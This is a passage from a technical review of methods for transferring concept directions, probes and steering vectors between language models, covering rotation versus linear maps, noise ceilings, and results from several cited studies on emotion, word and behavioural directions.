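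The percentages depend on the task and on the 20 models, and choices among three objects carry far less information than full activations. But the maps in this experiment passed the usual test of predicting new data, and passing it wasn't enough to identify which model the data came from. Likewise, a high score after a flexible fit can show that B's concept direction is predictable from A without showing that A resembles B more than other models do.

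### Rigid maps miss real correspondences

The opposite error is just as possible. Suppose B is an exact copy of A except that one of its two axes is ten times longer. A's direction $(1,1)$ corresponds to $(10,1)$ in B, and the best rotation for evenly spread activations leaves every vector where it is. The cosine is then

$$\frac{11}{\sqrt2\sqrt{101}}\approx0.77,$$

although a linear map carries every direction exactly. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their own method: a low score under a single rotation doesn't show that two models share nothing, because the relationship might involve uneven stretching, different rotations in different regions, or a nonlinear map.

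The five-model comparison by Gabriel and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They tried to match each text's representation in one model to the same text's representation in another, choosing among 32 held-out texts, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. One method used an unrestricted linear map for each pair of models. The other reduced every model's representations to 100 principal components and rotated all five sets towards their common average. At the final layer, the rotations were right 91–93% of the time and the linear maps 82–85%. In the middle layers, the rotations were right only 26–40% of the time and the linear maps 56–67%.

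The linear maps had up to four million coefficients and were fitted on only 128 texts, which would normally hurt their performance on new texts. They still did better than the rotations in the middle layers, so the rotations must have missed a real relationship there. One likely reason is that two principal components hold at least 98% of the variance in the transformers' middle layers. A least-squares rotation gives almost all its weight to those two, while an unpenalized linear regression fits each target coordinate separately.

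Whitening removes part of the problem. If $b=Ma$ for some invertible matrix $M$, and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the covariances of the activations, then $C_B=MC_AM^\top$. The matrix that connects the whitened activations is $Q=C_B^{-1/2}MC_A^{1/2}$, and

$$QQ^\top=C_B^{-1/2}MC_AM^\top C_B^{-1/2}=I .$$

So $Q$ is orthogonal, and after whitening, a rotation can capture any invertible linear relationship, including the stretched copy above. The alignment that Shang and colleagues describe as rigid is therefore rigid only in the whitened space. Unlike a full linear map, it still can't discard an axis that only one model has.

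Reporting scores from both kinds of map is useful because each can mislead differently. If the linear map scores much higher on held-out data, the models share information but not the angles between directions.

Data preparation before fitting the map also affects scores. Gabriel and colleagues initially included the held-out texts when computing the principal components, which raised retrieval accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. The components contain no information about which activations form a pair, but they preserved the held-out texts better than components computed without them. The effect was small here and is easy to avoid by fitting every step, including the mean and the whitening, on the training data alone.

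Shang and colleagues fitted every step on separate data, but two other choices probably raised their scores. First, they split the concepts at random rather than by family, so when a dog breed was held out, closely related breeds could have been in the fitting set. Second, the scores depended on how many principal components they kept. On individual images and captions, keeping 20 components instead of 500 raised the average displacement cosine from 0.45 to 0.69 between vision models and from 0.73 to 0.84 between language models.

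### The ceiling from noisy directions

Researchers have also measured a ceiling for Avitan and Golan's task. People disagree about which object is the odd one out, so no model can predict every choice. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 sets of objects, a person's answer matched the majority choice of the other 29 in 67.8% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model with 65% accuracy is therefore close to the ceiling.

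Researchers compute a concept direction from a sample of texts, and a different sample would give a somewhat different direction. This noise lowers the cosine between two models' directions even if the models agree perfectly. The activations themselves don't add noise, because a model normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same text.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the unit directions that unlimited data would give for A and B, with $u$ already rotated into B's space by a map fitted on other data. The directions that researchers actually compute are

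$$x=su+\varepsilon,\qquad y=tv+\eta,$$

where $s$ and $t$ are lengths and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are the sampling errors. Assume that the errors are independent of each other and isotropic, meaning that they are equally likely to point in any direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they will then be nearly perpendicular to $u$, to $v$ and to each other. The inner product $x^\top y$ is about $st\,u^\top v$, while the errors make both vectors longer, so

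$$\cos(x,y)\approx\cos(u,v)\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\|\varepsilon\|^2}}\cdot\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+\|\eta\|^2}} .$$

To estimate the two fractions, researchers can compute each model's direction twice, from separate texts. The two versions for A share $su$ but have different errors, so their cosine is

$$r_A\approx\frac{s^2}{s^2+\|\varepsilon\|^2},$$

which is the square of A's fraction. The same holds for B, and therefore

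$$\text{observed cosine}\approx\text{true cosine}\times\sqrt{r_Ar_B} .$$

The ceiling is the square root of the product of the two models' split-half cosines, and it is the cosine we would observe if the true directions were identical. Xing and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 after applying their ImageNet map. With hypothetical split-half cosines of 0.8 in one model and 0.7 in the other, the ceiling would be $\sqrt{0.56}\approx0.75$, and the corrected cosine would be $0.47/0.75\approx0.63$.

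This calculation assumes that each half was as large as the sample used to compute the observed cosine. If the halves came from splitting that sample in two, the full-sample directions have half the squared error of the half-sample directions, and each $r$ should first be converted to $2r/(1+r)$. The values 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.89 and 0.82, the ceiling rises to 0.86, and the corrected cosine falls to 0.55.

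### When the correction fails

Independence of the errors is the assumption most likely to be false. Researchers usually compute both models' directions from the same inputs, so any chance link between fear and length in the sample tilts both directions the same way and raises the observed cosine, as the biased data did in the toy example. If two identical models are given the same texts, the observed cosine is 1 however small the sample is. With split-half cosines of 0.8, the formula would correct it to 1.25, which is impossible. Xing and colleagues used the same image collection for both models, so a corrected value of 0.55 or 0.63 would probably be too high. Using different texts for each model avoids this shared error.

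Isotropic errors are also an idealization. If the errors lie mostly along a few high-variance axes, their chance overlaps are no longer negligible, and a single split can give a misleading $r$. Averaging over many splits helps. A linear map that isn't a rotation can stretch the errors more or less than the direction itself, so the split-half cosine for A should be computed from the mapped directions. When the split-half cosines are very low, the correction is too unstable to use. If both are 0.2, it multiplies the observed cosine, including any chance fluctuation, by five.

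*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides evidence on the size of sampling errors. Braun computed difference-of-means steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500.

Those cosines aren't split-half values, because the 100 pairs are among the 500. If $k$ is the squared error of a single pair relative to the squared length of the true direction, the expected cosine between a vector from $n$ pairs and one from $N$ pairs that include them is

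$$\sqrt{\frac{1+k/N}{1+k/n}} .$$

A cosine of 0.9 with $n=100$ and $N=500$ gives $k\approx31$. Two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of $1/(1+0.31)\approx0.76$. With 250 pairs each, the number Braun normally used, the cosine would be about 0.89. Vectors for behaviours that were hard to steer tended to need more pairs to stabilise, so the ceiling varies between concepts, even in the same model.

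More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove errors that affect both halves equally. Braun also computed each behaviour's vector with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of this spread arises because the activation was recorded at the answer in some formats and just before it in others. But the three formats recorded just before the answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. For two of those three, ten pairs were enough to bring the agreement between samples above 0.95 for most behaviours. These directions would score as almost perfectly reliable on a split-half test, even though changing the prompt format rotates them by more than 60 degrees.

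None of the prompt formats was clearly better for steering, so there is no obvious way to choose the correct direction. The split-half ceiling is therefore too high when two models' directions come from different prompts or datasets. A better ceiling is the cosine between directions from the same two sources in a single model, as in Hollowell's comparisons of each Gemma model with itself across story topics. If changing the prompt format gives a cosine of 0.4 within Llama 2, then a cosine of 0.4 between Llama 2 with one format and another model with the other format is not evidence that the models differ.

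## Studies that apply both kinds of map to the same concepts

Xing and colleagues fitted maps from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL on ImageNet and on neutral faces, which gave average cosines of 0.47 and 0.70 for six emotion directions. A rotation fitted on five of those directions gave a cosine of only 0.30 for the sixth. Much of the gap arises because five directions leave most of the rotation undetermined, so the gap alone does not show that activation maps reveal agreement that is missed when the map is fitted on emotion directions.

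### Six emotions from seven sources

Xing and colleagues studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters. They computed a separate set of directions from each of seven sources: stories by three language models, two collections of face photographs (AffectNet and RAF-DB), and portraits and emotional scenes from an image generator. Much as Hollowell did, they computed each direction by subtracting the mean over the emotions, filtering out the main directions of variation on neutral stimuli, and scaling the result to length 1.

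A rotation from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, fitted on all six pairs, gave average cosines between 0.98 and 1.00. Xing and colleagues call this kind of score optimistic. When they replaced one model's RAF-DB directions with random vectors, the fitted cosine was still 0.87.

Two sets of six random directions would fit even better, at about 0.9997 by the earlier calculation. The control scores lower because one side still consists of real emotion vectors. These sum to roughly zero and therefore span only five dimensions, while six random vectors span six. The best average cosine that a rotation can reach between them is about

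$$\frac{1}{\sqrt6}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sqrt{p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the emotion vectors' variance along their $j$th principal axis. The published shares for RAF-DB give 0.87 for either model. Subtracting the mean from the random vectors as well, and rescaling them to length 1, would raise the figure to about 0.96. So most of the difference between the control's 0.87 and the real vectors' 0.99 comes from centring, which the random vectors did not undergo.

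### The most that five emotions can predict

The held-out cosines need a similar check. The six vectors sum to about zero, so the held-out vector could be inferred from the other five. Xing and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the mean of the five training vectors before each fit. Also subtracting that mean from the held-out vector $a_6$ makes little difference to the cosine, because the mean is about $-a_6/5$ and subtracting it lengthens $a_6$ without changing its direction.

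However, the five training vectors have only four independent differences, while the six emotion vectors span five dimensions. The fit therefore leaves out one direction $n$, along which the training vectors don't differ.

To see how much of $a_6$ lies along $n$, suppose that the six vectors have length 1 and sum to zero. If the five training vectors each have an inner product of $c$ with $n$, then $a_6$ has an inner product of $-5c$. Let $G$ be the table of cosines among the six vectors and $G^+$ its pseudoinverse, which inverts it within the five dimensions. Solving for $n$ gives $\|n\|^2=36c^2G^+_{66}$, so the share of $a_6$'s squared length along $n$ is $25/(36\,G^+_{66})$. The fit can predict only the rest. Averaged over the six choices of held-out emotion, the predictable share is at most

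$$1-\frac{25}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}1/p_j}.$$

This is also roughly the highest average cosine to expect if the two models arrange the emotions identically, because the part along $n$ points in an arbitrary direction. The table compares this bound with the results from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, and lists two bounds where the models' variance shares give different ones. The last column shows how many standard deviations the held-out cosine is above the average for shuffled labels.

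| Source of the directions | Held-out cosine | Approximate bound | Standard deviations above shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.32 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.34 | 0.34–0.39 | 3.39 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.38 | 0.38–0.40 | 3.73 |
| AffectNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.33–0.35 | 3.16 |
| RAF-DB photographs | 0.23 | 0.27–0.30 | 2.60 |
| Generated portraits | 0.45 | 0.51–0.62 | 3.63 |
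| Generated scenes | 0.36 | 0.36–0.46 | 3.28 |

The average held-out cosine of 0.31 is close to the maximum possible on this test, even for two models with exactly the same relations among the emotions. This is clearest for the Gemini stories, where the cosine is only 0.13 but equals the maximum for those stories and is further above its shuffled baseline than the 0.30 for AffectNet.

### Maps fitted on photographs

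Photographs vary in many more ways than five emotion vectors do, so they determine more of the rotation. With 100 photographs instead of 3,000, the average cosine for the AffectNet directions was 0.14 after the ImageNet map and 0.38 after the neutral-face map. Even 3,000 pairs can't fully determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, so more photographs might raise the scores.

Xing and colleagues also combined the two methods by applying the photograph map, then fitting a further rotation on five emotions and testing on the sixth. The further rotation raised the cosine from 0.47 to 0.58 with the ImageNet map and from 0.70 to 0.76 with the neutral-face map. It changes as little as possible outside what the five emotions determine, so the combined map stays close to the photograph map there. Starting from a random rotation instead of the photograph map gave a cosine of 0.32, about the same as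 using the emotions alone.

They then tested the mapped directions by steering. The table shows how much adding a mapped AffectNet direction raised the log-probability of the matching emotion.

| From and to | No map | ImageNet map | Neutral-face map | Target's own directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL | 0.04 | 3.33 | 4.11 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3-VL to Ministral-3 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
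| Ministral-3 to InternVL3.5 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.52 | 2.19 |
| InternVL3.5 to Ministral-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.29 |

The ImageNet map preserved 52–67% of the native effect, and the neutral-face map preserved 69–89%. In all four pairings, adding the direction mapped by either method also lowered the average log-probability of the other five emotions, and subtracting it reversed both effects.

The remaining pair of models shows how much error the maps introduce. InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3, and its directions already match Qwen3-VL's without a map, with a cosine of 0.93 for the Qwen3-Max stories. The neutral-face map lowers that cosine to 0.27, and the ImageNet map to 0.35. Neither set of photographs seems to vary much along the directions that separate emotions in stories. Ministral-3's story directions had cosines of only 0.18–0.29 with their counterparts after the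 same kinds of map. Because these maps also lower the cosine between directions that already match, those low values are weak evidence that the models differ.

A higher cosine doesn't guarantee stronger steering either. For AffectNet directions mapped from InternVL3.5 to Qwen3-VL, the neutral-face map raised the cosine from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered the steering effect from 4.83 to 4.46.

Two directions with a low cosine can have similar effects even within a single model, where no map is needed. In Qwen3-VL, the directions from its own stories had an average cosine of only 0.25 with the AffectNet directions. On AffectNet faces, they still raised the matching emotion by 4.77, compared with 4.96 for the directions from photographs.

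The held-out cosines of 0.29–0.53 between stories and images also include some of this original overlap, so they are only partly predictions from the other emotions. The fit leaves anything it doesn't determine close to its original coordinates, which are already correct within one model.

### Word directions defined by their effect on the output

A vocabulary offers thousands of concepts instead of six. Murphy and Brostow used words, and they defined a word's direction by its effect on the model's output instead of by a difference of means. For word $t$ at a given layer, the direction is

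$$v_t=J^\top u_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the output weight vector used to compute the word's score, and $J$ is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the final activations with respect to that layer's activations), averaged over many texts. To a first approximation, $v_t$ is the direction that raises the word's score the most for a given amount of steering.

The study used 17 language models from five families and formed 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each pair, it fitted a rotation on the directions of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, none of which shared a stem with any word used in the fit. The rotation is therefore an alignment map, fitted on a thousand times as many concepts as the emotion fit.

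To score a mapped direction, they steered the receiving model with it and recorded the change in log-probability of 2,499 other words. Steering towards "violin", for example, should raise the log-probability of "cello" more than that of "gravel". They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the changes produced by the receiver's own direction for the same word.

| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
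|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation after whitening | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge between output weights only | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

Ridge regression did better than a rotation on held-out words by this measure. Whitening nearly closed the gap, so ridge's advantage comes mostly from rescaling axes.

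Rotation did slightly better than ridge at the simpler task of making the held-out word the model's top prediction. In the middle layers, it succeeded for 95.5% of words, compared with 91.7% for ridge and 98.2% for the receiver's own directions. In the late layers, it matched or beat ridge in 49 of the 56 pairs. Ridge may shrink the weaker axes that distinguish a word from its near-synonyms, which would weaken the effect on the target word more than it would change the overall pattern of side effects.

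Murphy and Brostow also fitted maps on each word's average activation over text snippets that end in that word. For these maps, the rank correlation between language models was 0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with ridge. But they carry the word's average activation instead of $v_t$, so the comparison changes both the direction and the map. It shows which combination transfers better, not which map is better for a given direction. The maps also differ from a reconstruction map fitted on individual inputs, because they were fitted on averages.

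The ranking varied more when the receiver wasn't a language model. In one test, they added the mapped difference between two object words to the image activations of Qwen3-VL and asked the model what the picture showed. In another, they added mapped directions to the text input of SDXL, an image generator. They also mapped directions both ways between language models and image classifiers trained without any text.

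| Test | Rotation of word directions | Ridge on word directions | Rotation of activations | Receiver's own directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | – | 99% |
| The same, with maps fitted on 512 words | 80% | – | 41% | – |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 51% | 89% |
| Language model to classifier, share of native effect | 23% | 27% | 26% | 100% |
| Classifier to language model, share of native effect | 20% | 23% | 44% | 100% |

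The Qwen3-VL figures in the first row use the steering strength that worked best for each map. At the strength that worked best for ridge, ridge led 85% to 72%. The 41% for activations also understates how well they work, because the target activations came from cluttered photographs. With a different set of object words and clean crops of single objects, activations reached 47% and word directions 58%. With shuffled word pairs or random directions, the model named the new object in less than 1% of those tests, so every real map did far better than chance.

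### Shared prompts instead of a fitted map

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid choosing between rotation and ridge by not fitting a map at all. As in Maiorca's basic method, shared examples supply the common coordinates. They run 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, through each model, subtract the mean activation and scale each result to length 1. A direction $v$ in model A then becomes a list of 300 numbers, its inner products with the anchors:

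$$u=\hat A v,$$

where the rows of $\hat A$ are A's anchor activations.

The anchor method is similar to a fitted map. To steer an unseen model B with a direction $v$ from A, Kim and Han multiply the list $\hat A v$ by $\hat B^\top$, which gives $\hat B^\top\hat A v$. The matrix $\hat B^\top\hat A$ is the sum $\sum_i b_i a_i^\top$ over the anchors. Orthogonal Procrustes starts from the same kind of sum but discards its singular values, whereas the anchor method keeps them and so gives extra weight to axes along which both models' anchors vary strongly. Murphy and Brostow show that ridge regression approaches $\hat B^\top\hat A$, up to scale, when the penalty becomes very large.

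The extra weight can make different directions look alike. Suppose the anchors have 99 times as much variance along one axis as along another. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but the cosine between their lists is $(99-1)/(99+1)=0.98$. High cosines in anchor coordinates therefore need to be compared with the cosines between unrelated directions.

Kim and Han compared ten behavioural directions, including refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, in one model from each of five families. Each direction is the difference between the means for 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the same direction had an average cosine of 0.79 between families. Gemma-2's average with the other four was 0.19, and some of its directions pointed partly the opposite way.

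The 0.79 is probably somewhat high, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximize this agreement. But a test on new prompts suggests that the lists distinguish the ten behaviours. Kim and Han left one model out, trained a classifier on the anchor coordinates of the others, and applied it to the left-out model. For the four families that agree, the classifier chose the right behaviour for 83% of prompts on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

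Gemma's results on this test look more like the effect of distorted coordinates than of missing concepts. The classifier recognized only 1% of its maths prompts as maths, but when the task was only to separate maths from other prompts, the ranking was right 97% of the time. Jeong found a similarly low correlation for Gemma-3 1B, whose activations nearly all point the same way. Murphy and Brostow examined late-layer word directions and found coordinates with extreme variance only in Gemma-3 models. If Gemma-2 has the same property, a few coordinates could dominate its similarity to every anchor.

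Other methods can transfer directions to Gemma. Xing and colleagues averaged the aligned emotion directions from their three models and mapped the averages into Gemma-3 12B and 27B, where the mapped directions still selectively steered how the models read faces.

### From a match to a shared direction

The results lend themselves to an argument with three premises:

1. The researchers fitted the map without using the concept.
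2. The mapped direction matches the native one better than a suitable baseline does.
3. Features that are merely correlated with the concept don't explain the match.
4. Therefore the two models share the concept's direction.

A map can easily be fitted without a concept's labels, but it is hard to fit one that works if the inputs exclude the concept altogether, because a linear map is undetermined along any direction in which the fitting inputs don't vary. If nothing in the ImageNet photographs varied along the fear direction, the fit could map that direction correctly only by chance. A successful transfer therefore suggests that the photographs contained either fear or the visual features that make up the direction. The neutral faces came from AffectNet, as did the emotion directions tested, and faces labelled neutral still differ in expression. This may partly explain why they worked better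 than ImageNet.

In their tests on words, Murphy and Brostow kept words that shared a stem with a test word out of the fitting set, but not synonyms, so the set probably contained words similar in meaning to most test words. In their most demanding test, they fitted a rotation on the average activations of 6,000 words, leaving out the trait words and their stems, and used it to map directions for seven personality traits from one model to another. Across 12 pairings of four assistant models, the mapped directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, with a 95% interval of 38–78%.

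The premise holds only partly for Kim and Han. They construct the unseen model's steering direction without using labelled prompts from that model. But as they describe it, choosing the layer with the best agreement requires every model's own directions, and therefore labelled prompts from the unseen model too.

The second premise has the best support of the three if "matches" means only "beats chance". For all seven sources in the table of held-out emotions, the average cosine over emotions exceeds the threshold of two standard deviations that Xing and colleagues set. Results for individual emotions vary, however. For RAF-DB, the held-out cosines were 0.41 for fear, 0.01 for sadness and 0.00 for surprise, so that test is not evidence that the models share a direction for surprise. Two directions can also differ substantially even when their cosine is clearly above chance. The 0.47 from the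 ImageNet map corresponds to an angle of 62 degrees, and only 22% of the mapped direction's squared length lies along the native one. Sampling noise lowers the highest cosine one could expect below 1, but probably not by enough to explain an angle that large.

Correlated features are the weakest point of the argument. For example, the RAF-DB disgust direction in Qwen3-VL evidently contains a good deal besides disgust. When Xing and colleagues ranked test photographs by their similarity to this direction, 46% of the top 50 showed happy faces, 44% neutral ones and only 8% disgusted ones. The direction still has some use, since it helps to identify 60% of disgusted faces in a choice among six emotions once the average activation is subtracted.

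The relations among the RAF-DB directions are nevertheless similar across the three models, with correlations of 0.87–0.93 between models. Within any one model, the median correlation between the RAF-DB relations and those from another source is only 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the other sources. A map between models could therefore pass every held-out test on RAF-DB while capturing mostly structure specific to that dataset.

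Several of Kim and Han's directions have the same weakness because their positive and negative prompts come from different benchmarks. The toxicity direction contrasts toxic online comments with news articles, so it could just as well separate comments from news. Detection was almost perfect for toxicity, at 1.00 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It was lower for sentiment (0.88) and emotion (0.77), which each take both sets of prompts from a single benchmark.

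Murphy and Brostow tested correlated features most directly. They rotated GloVe vectors, which record only how words co-occur in text, into Qwen3-VL. With these vectors, the model named the new object 51% of the time, compared with 74% with their own word directions limited to the same 300 dimensions. Word co-occurrence alone is enough for about two-thirds of the transfer.

In the image classifiers, related classes shared two-thirds of the rise in a target class's score, so a direction for one breed of dog mostly raised the scores of dogs in general. The intended class gained more than any related class in 47% of tests, against 29% expected by chance, so some of the transferred effect is specific to the concept.

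If all three premises held for a concept, the conclusion would be reasonable for that concept, that source of stimuli and that kind of map. A mapped direction that fails to match doesn't disprove the conclusion, because the mismatch may come from the map, as it did for the story directions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL.

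## Carrying a probe and carrying a steering direction

Multiplying a direction by a fitted map gives the right vector for steering the second model, but can make a good probe useless. Researchers add a steering direction to an activation, whereas they use a probe to score one. Each therefore needs its own rule for moving between models, and the two rules can turn the same vector into quite different ones.

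### Deriving the two rules

Let $b\approx Ma+m$ be a map from A's activations to B's, where $m$ is a constant offset. Steering A moves its activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$, and the predicted activation in B then moves by

$$\big(M(a+\delta)+m\big)-\big(Ma+m\big)=M\delta .$$

The offset cancels, so the steering direction for B is $M\delta$.

A probe $w$ in A gives each activation the score $w^\top a$. To score B's activations with it, we first have to convert them into A's coordinates, which takes the reverse map $a\approx Nb+n$. Substituting this into the score gives

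$$w^\top a\approx w^\top(Nb+n)=(N^\top w)^\top b+w^\top n .$$

The probe for B is therefore $N^\top w$. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't change how texts rank, but a fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" would have to be adjusted for it.

If $N$ exactly undoes $M$, then

$$(N^\top w)^\top(M\delta)=w^\top NM\delta=w^\top\delta ,$$

so steering along $\delta$ changes the probe's score by the same amount in both models. Using one rule for both vectors would usually break this equality.

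### A map that stretches one axis

Suppose again that B is a copy of A with its first axis ten times longer. Then $M$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and $N$ multiplies it by 0.1. If A's steering direction and A's probe are both $(1,1)$, the steering direction becomes $(10,1)$ in B and the probe becomes $(0.1,1)$. The cosine between them is

$$\frac{10\times0.1+1\times1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{1.01}}\approx0.20 ,$$

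so a single vector in A has turned into two vectors 79 degrees apart.

Each rule suits its own purpose. The activation $(3,2)$ has a probe score of 5 in A, and its counterpart in B is $(30,2)$. The score in B is also 5 with the probe $(0.1,1)$, but it is 302 with $(10,1)$, nearly all of it from the first coordinate. Steering with $(0.1,1)$ in B causes the opposite error. It has the same effect as adding $(0.01,1)$ in A, so it barely moves the activation along the first axis.

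A single cosine therefore can't show whether two models share a concept direction. If B's native vector is $(10,1)$, its cosine with A's mapped vector is 1 under the steering rule and 0.20 under the probe rule, even though B is an exact copy of A apart from the stretch. The cosine has a clear meaning only if both native vectors are probes or both are steering directions, and A's vector is mapped with the matching rule.

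### When the rules coincide

For a rotation or reflection $Q$, the reverse map is $Q^{-1}=Q^\top$, whose transpose is $Q$. Both rules then multiply by $Q$, so studies that use orthogonal Procrustes don't need to choose between them. In general, the rules for an invertible map $M$ agree on every direction, up to length, only if $M^\top M$ is a multiple of the identity, which means that $M$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

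Alignment maps avoid the choice in another way, because researchers fit them to the vectors themselves. A linear map fitted to differences of means will approximate $M$, while one fitted to probes will approximate $N^\top$. Applying either map to the other kind of vector would be the same mistake as using the wrong rule. Murphy and Brostow's word directions are gradients of a word's score, and these gradients change coordinates the way probes do, so an unrestricted map fitted to them isn't interchangeable with one fitted to activations.

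Reconstruction maps do require a choice. Without a penalty, the least-squares formulas for the two maps give

$$M=S_{BA}S_{AA}^{-1},\qquad N^\top=S_{BB}^{-1}S_{BA}.$$

Both rules contain $S_{BA}$, which measures how the two models' activations vary together. The probe rule then divides by B's own variation, which reduces the probe's weight on axes where B's activations vary a lot. The steering rule does not, so a mapped steering direction can have most of its length along those axes.

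### Why the best probe isn't the difference of means

Probes and steering directions also diverge within a single model, where no map is involved. How well a direction $w$ separates two classes depends on the gap between their average scores compared with the spread of scores within each class:

$$\frac{(w^\top\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w},\qquad \Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_0 .$$

The ratio is highest for $w\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. This direction matches that of the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$, only if within-class variance is the same in every direction or $\Delta\mu$ lies along a principal axis of the within-class variation.

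Suppose the class means differ by $(2,2)$ and the variance within each class is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If activations are normally distributed, the difference of means ranks a random positive example above a random negative one only 61% of the time. The best probe, which is proportional to $(0.01,1)$, does so 92% of the time. It gives the first axis almost no weight, although the concept shifts activations equally along both axes.

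The probe still contains enough information to recover the difference of means. If a share $\pi$ of the examples have the concept, the covariance of all the activations is $\Sigma_h=\Sigma_W+\pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$, and multiplying the probe by it gives

$$\Sigma_h\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu=\big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu .$$

As the probe's score rises, activations tend to move along the difference of means. The probe is the direction that measures this movement with the least noise.

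*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) raises a related objection to steering with probes. A probe is a function of activations rather than an activation, so adding it to an activation is valid only if the activation space has ordinary Euclidean geometry. The paper proposes "dual steering", which adds the probe in the space of such functions.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far apart the best probe and the best steering direction are. They varied the $\lambda$ in their probe formula, which moves the direction continuously from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of means. To compare steering directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that it changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same average amount. The best probes had a $\lambda$ close to the average within-class variance per dimension, while the best steering directions had a $\lambda$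 10 to 316 times as large. Across ten layers, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

We can explain most of this by assuming, as an approximation, that only the part of a push along the difference of means changes behaviour. A direction's steering effect should then depend on its cosine with the difference of means and on how hard one can push along it. Effects predicted this way correlated with the measured effects at 0.91–1.00 along the series.

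Sentiment seemed to be an exception only when the directions came from longer texts than the steering prompts. Sadeghi and Becker initially computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review and steered on prompts that contained only the first 24. The direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance, which is close to the best probe, then had 76–100% of the steering effect of the difference of means. When they used the same short texts for both, the figure fell to 22–54%, so a probe's apparent usefulness for steering can depend heavily on the texts.

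### Two rules across three models

Sadeghi and Becker then tested both kinds of transfer among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each model. They fitted ridge maps each way between every pair of models, using 12,800 neutral texts. These were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut to half its length. The truthfulness directions came from true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the sentiment directions came from the Yelp reviews.

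The probes kept a larger share of the target's native performance than the differences of means did in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen, where the probe kept 89% and the difference of means kept 93%.

As controls, Sadeghi and Becker also applied each rule to the wrong kind of vector and tried a Procrustes map for the probes. The table groups the pairs by whether they involve Gemma, and 100% means the carried vector did as well as the target's own vector.

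| Vector and rule | Between Llama and Qwen | Into Gemma | Out of Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, probe rule | 81–91% | 86–91% | 89–91% |
| Probe, steering rule | 62–86% | −10 to 17% | 83–87% |
| Probe, Procrustes | 80–95% | 57–90% | 90–93% |
| Difference of means, steering rule | 54–93% | 44–72% | 62–81% |
| Difference of means, probe rule | 39–85% | 21–32% | −13 to 7% |

Using the wrong rule hurts most when Gemma is involved. Gemma's own difference of means barely works as a probe, with an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it steers well. Sadeghi and Becker infer that most of its length lies along directions that don't carry the concept, like the noisy first axis in the example above. A probe carried into Gemma by the steering rule probably also gains a lot of length along such directions, which would explain why its performance falls to around chance.

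The failures in the other direction have a similar cause. The probe rule preserves what a vector detects, and Gemma's difference of means detects very little, so it has almost no steering effect when this rule carries it to Llama or Qwen. When the steering rule carries it instead, it has 62–81% of the effect of those models' own vectors.

The rotation did about as well as the probe rule in ten of the twelve comparisons and worse only for sentiment into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the rotation. Doing so would have shown whether differences of means still transfer less well when the same matrix carries both kinds of vector.

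### Low cosines with working directions

For sentiment, the differences of means carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, no closer than differences of means computed with shuffled labels. They still had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own. From the cosine alone, the models would seem to share no sentiment direction.

The excess length in Gemma's difference of means is probably the explanation again. When Sadeghi and Becker compared covariance-adjusted directions, the cosines were positive and reached 0.50 from Llama and 0.64 from Qwen. They were negative only for the difference of means itself.

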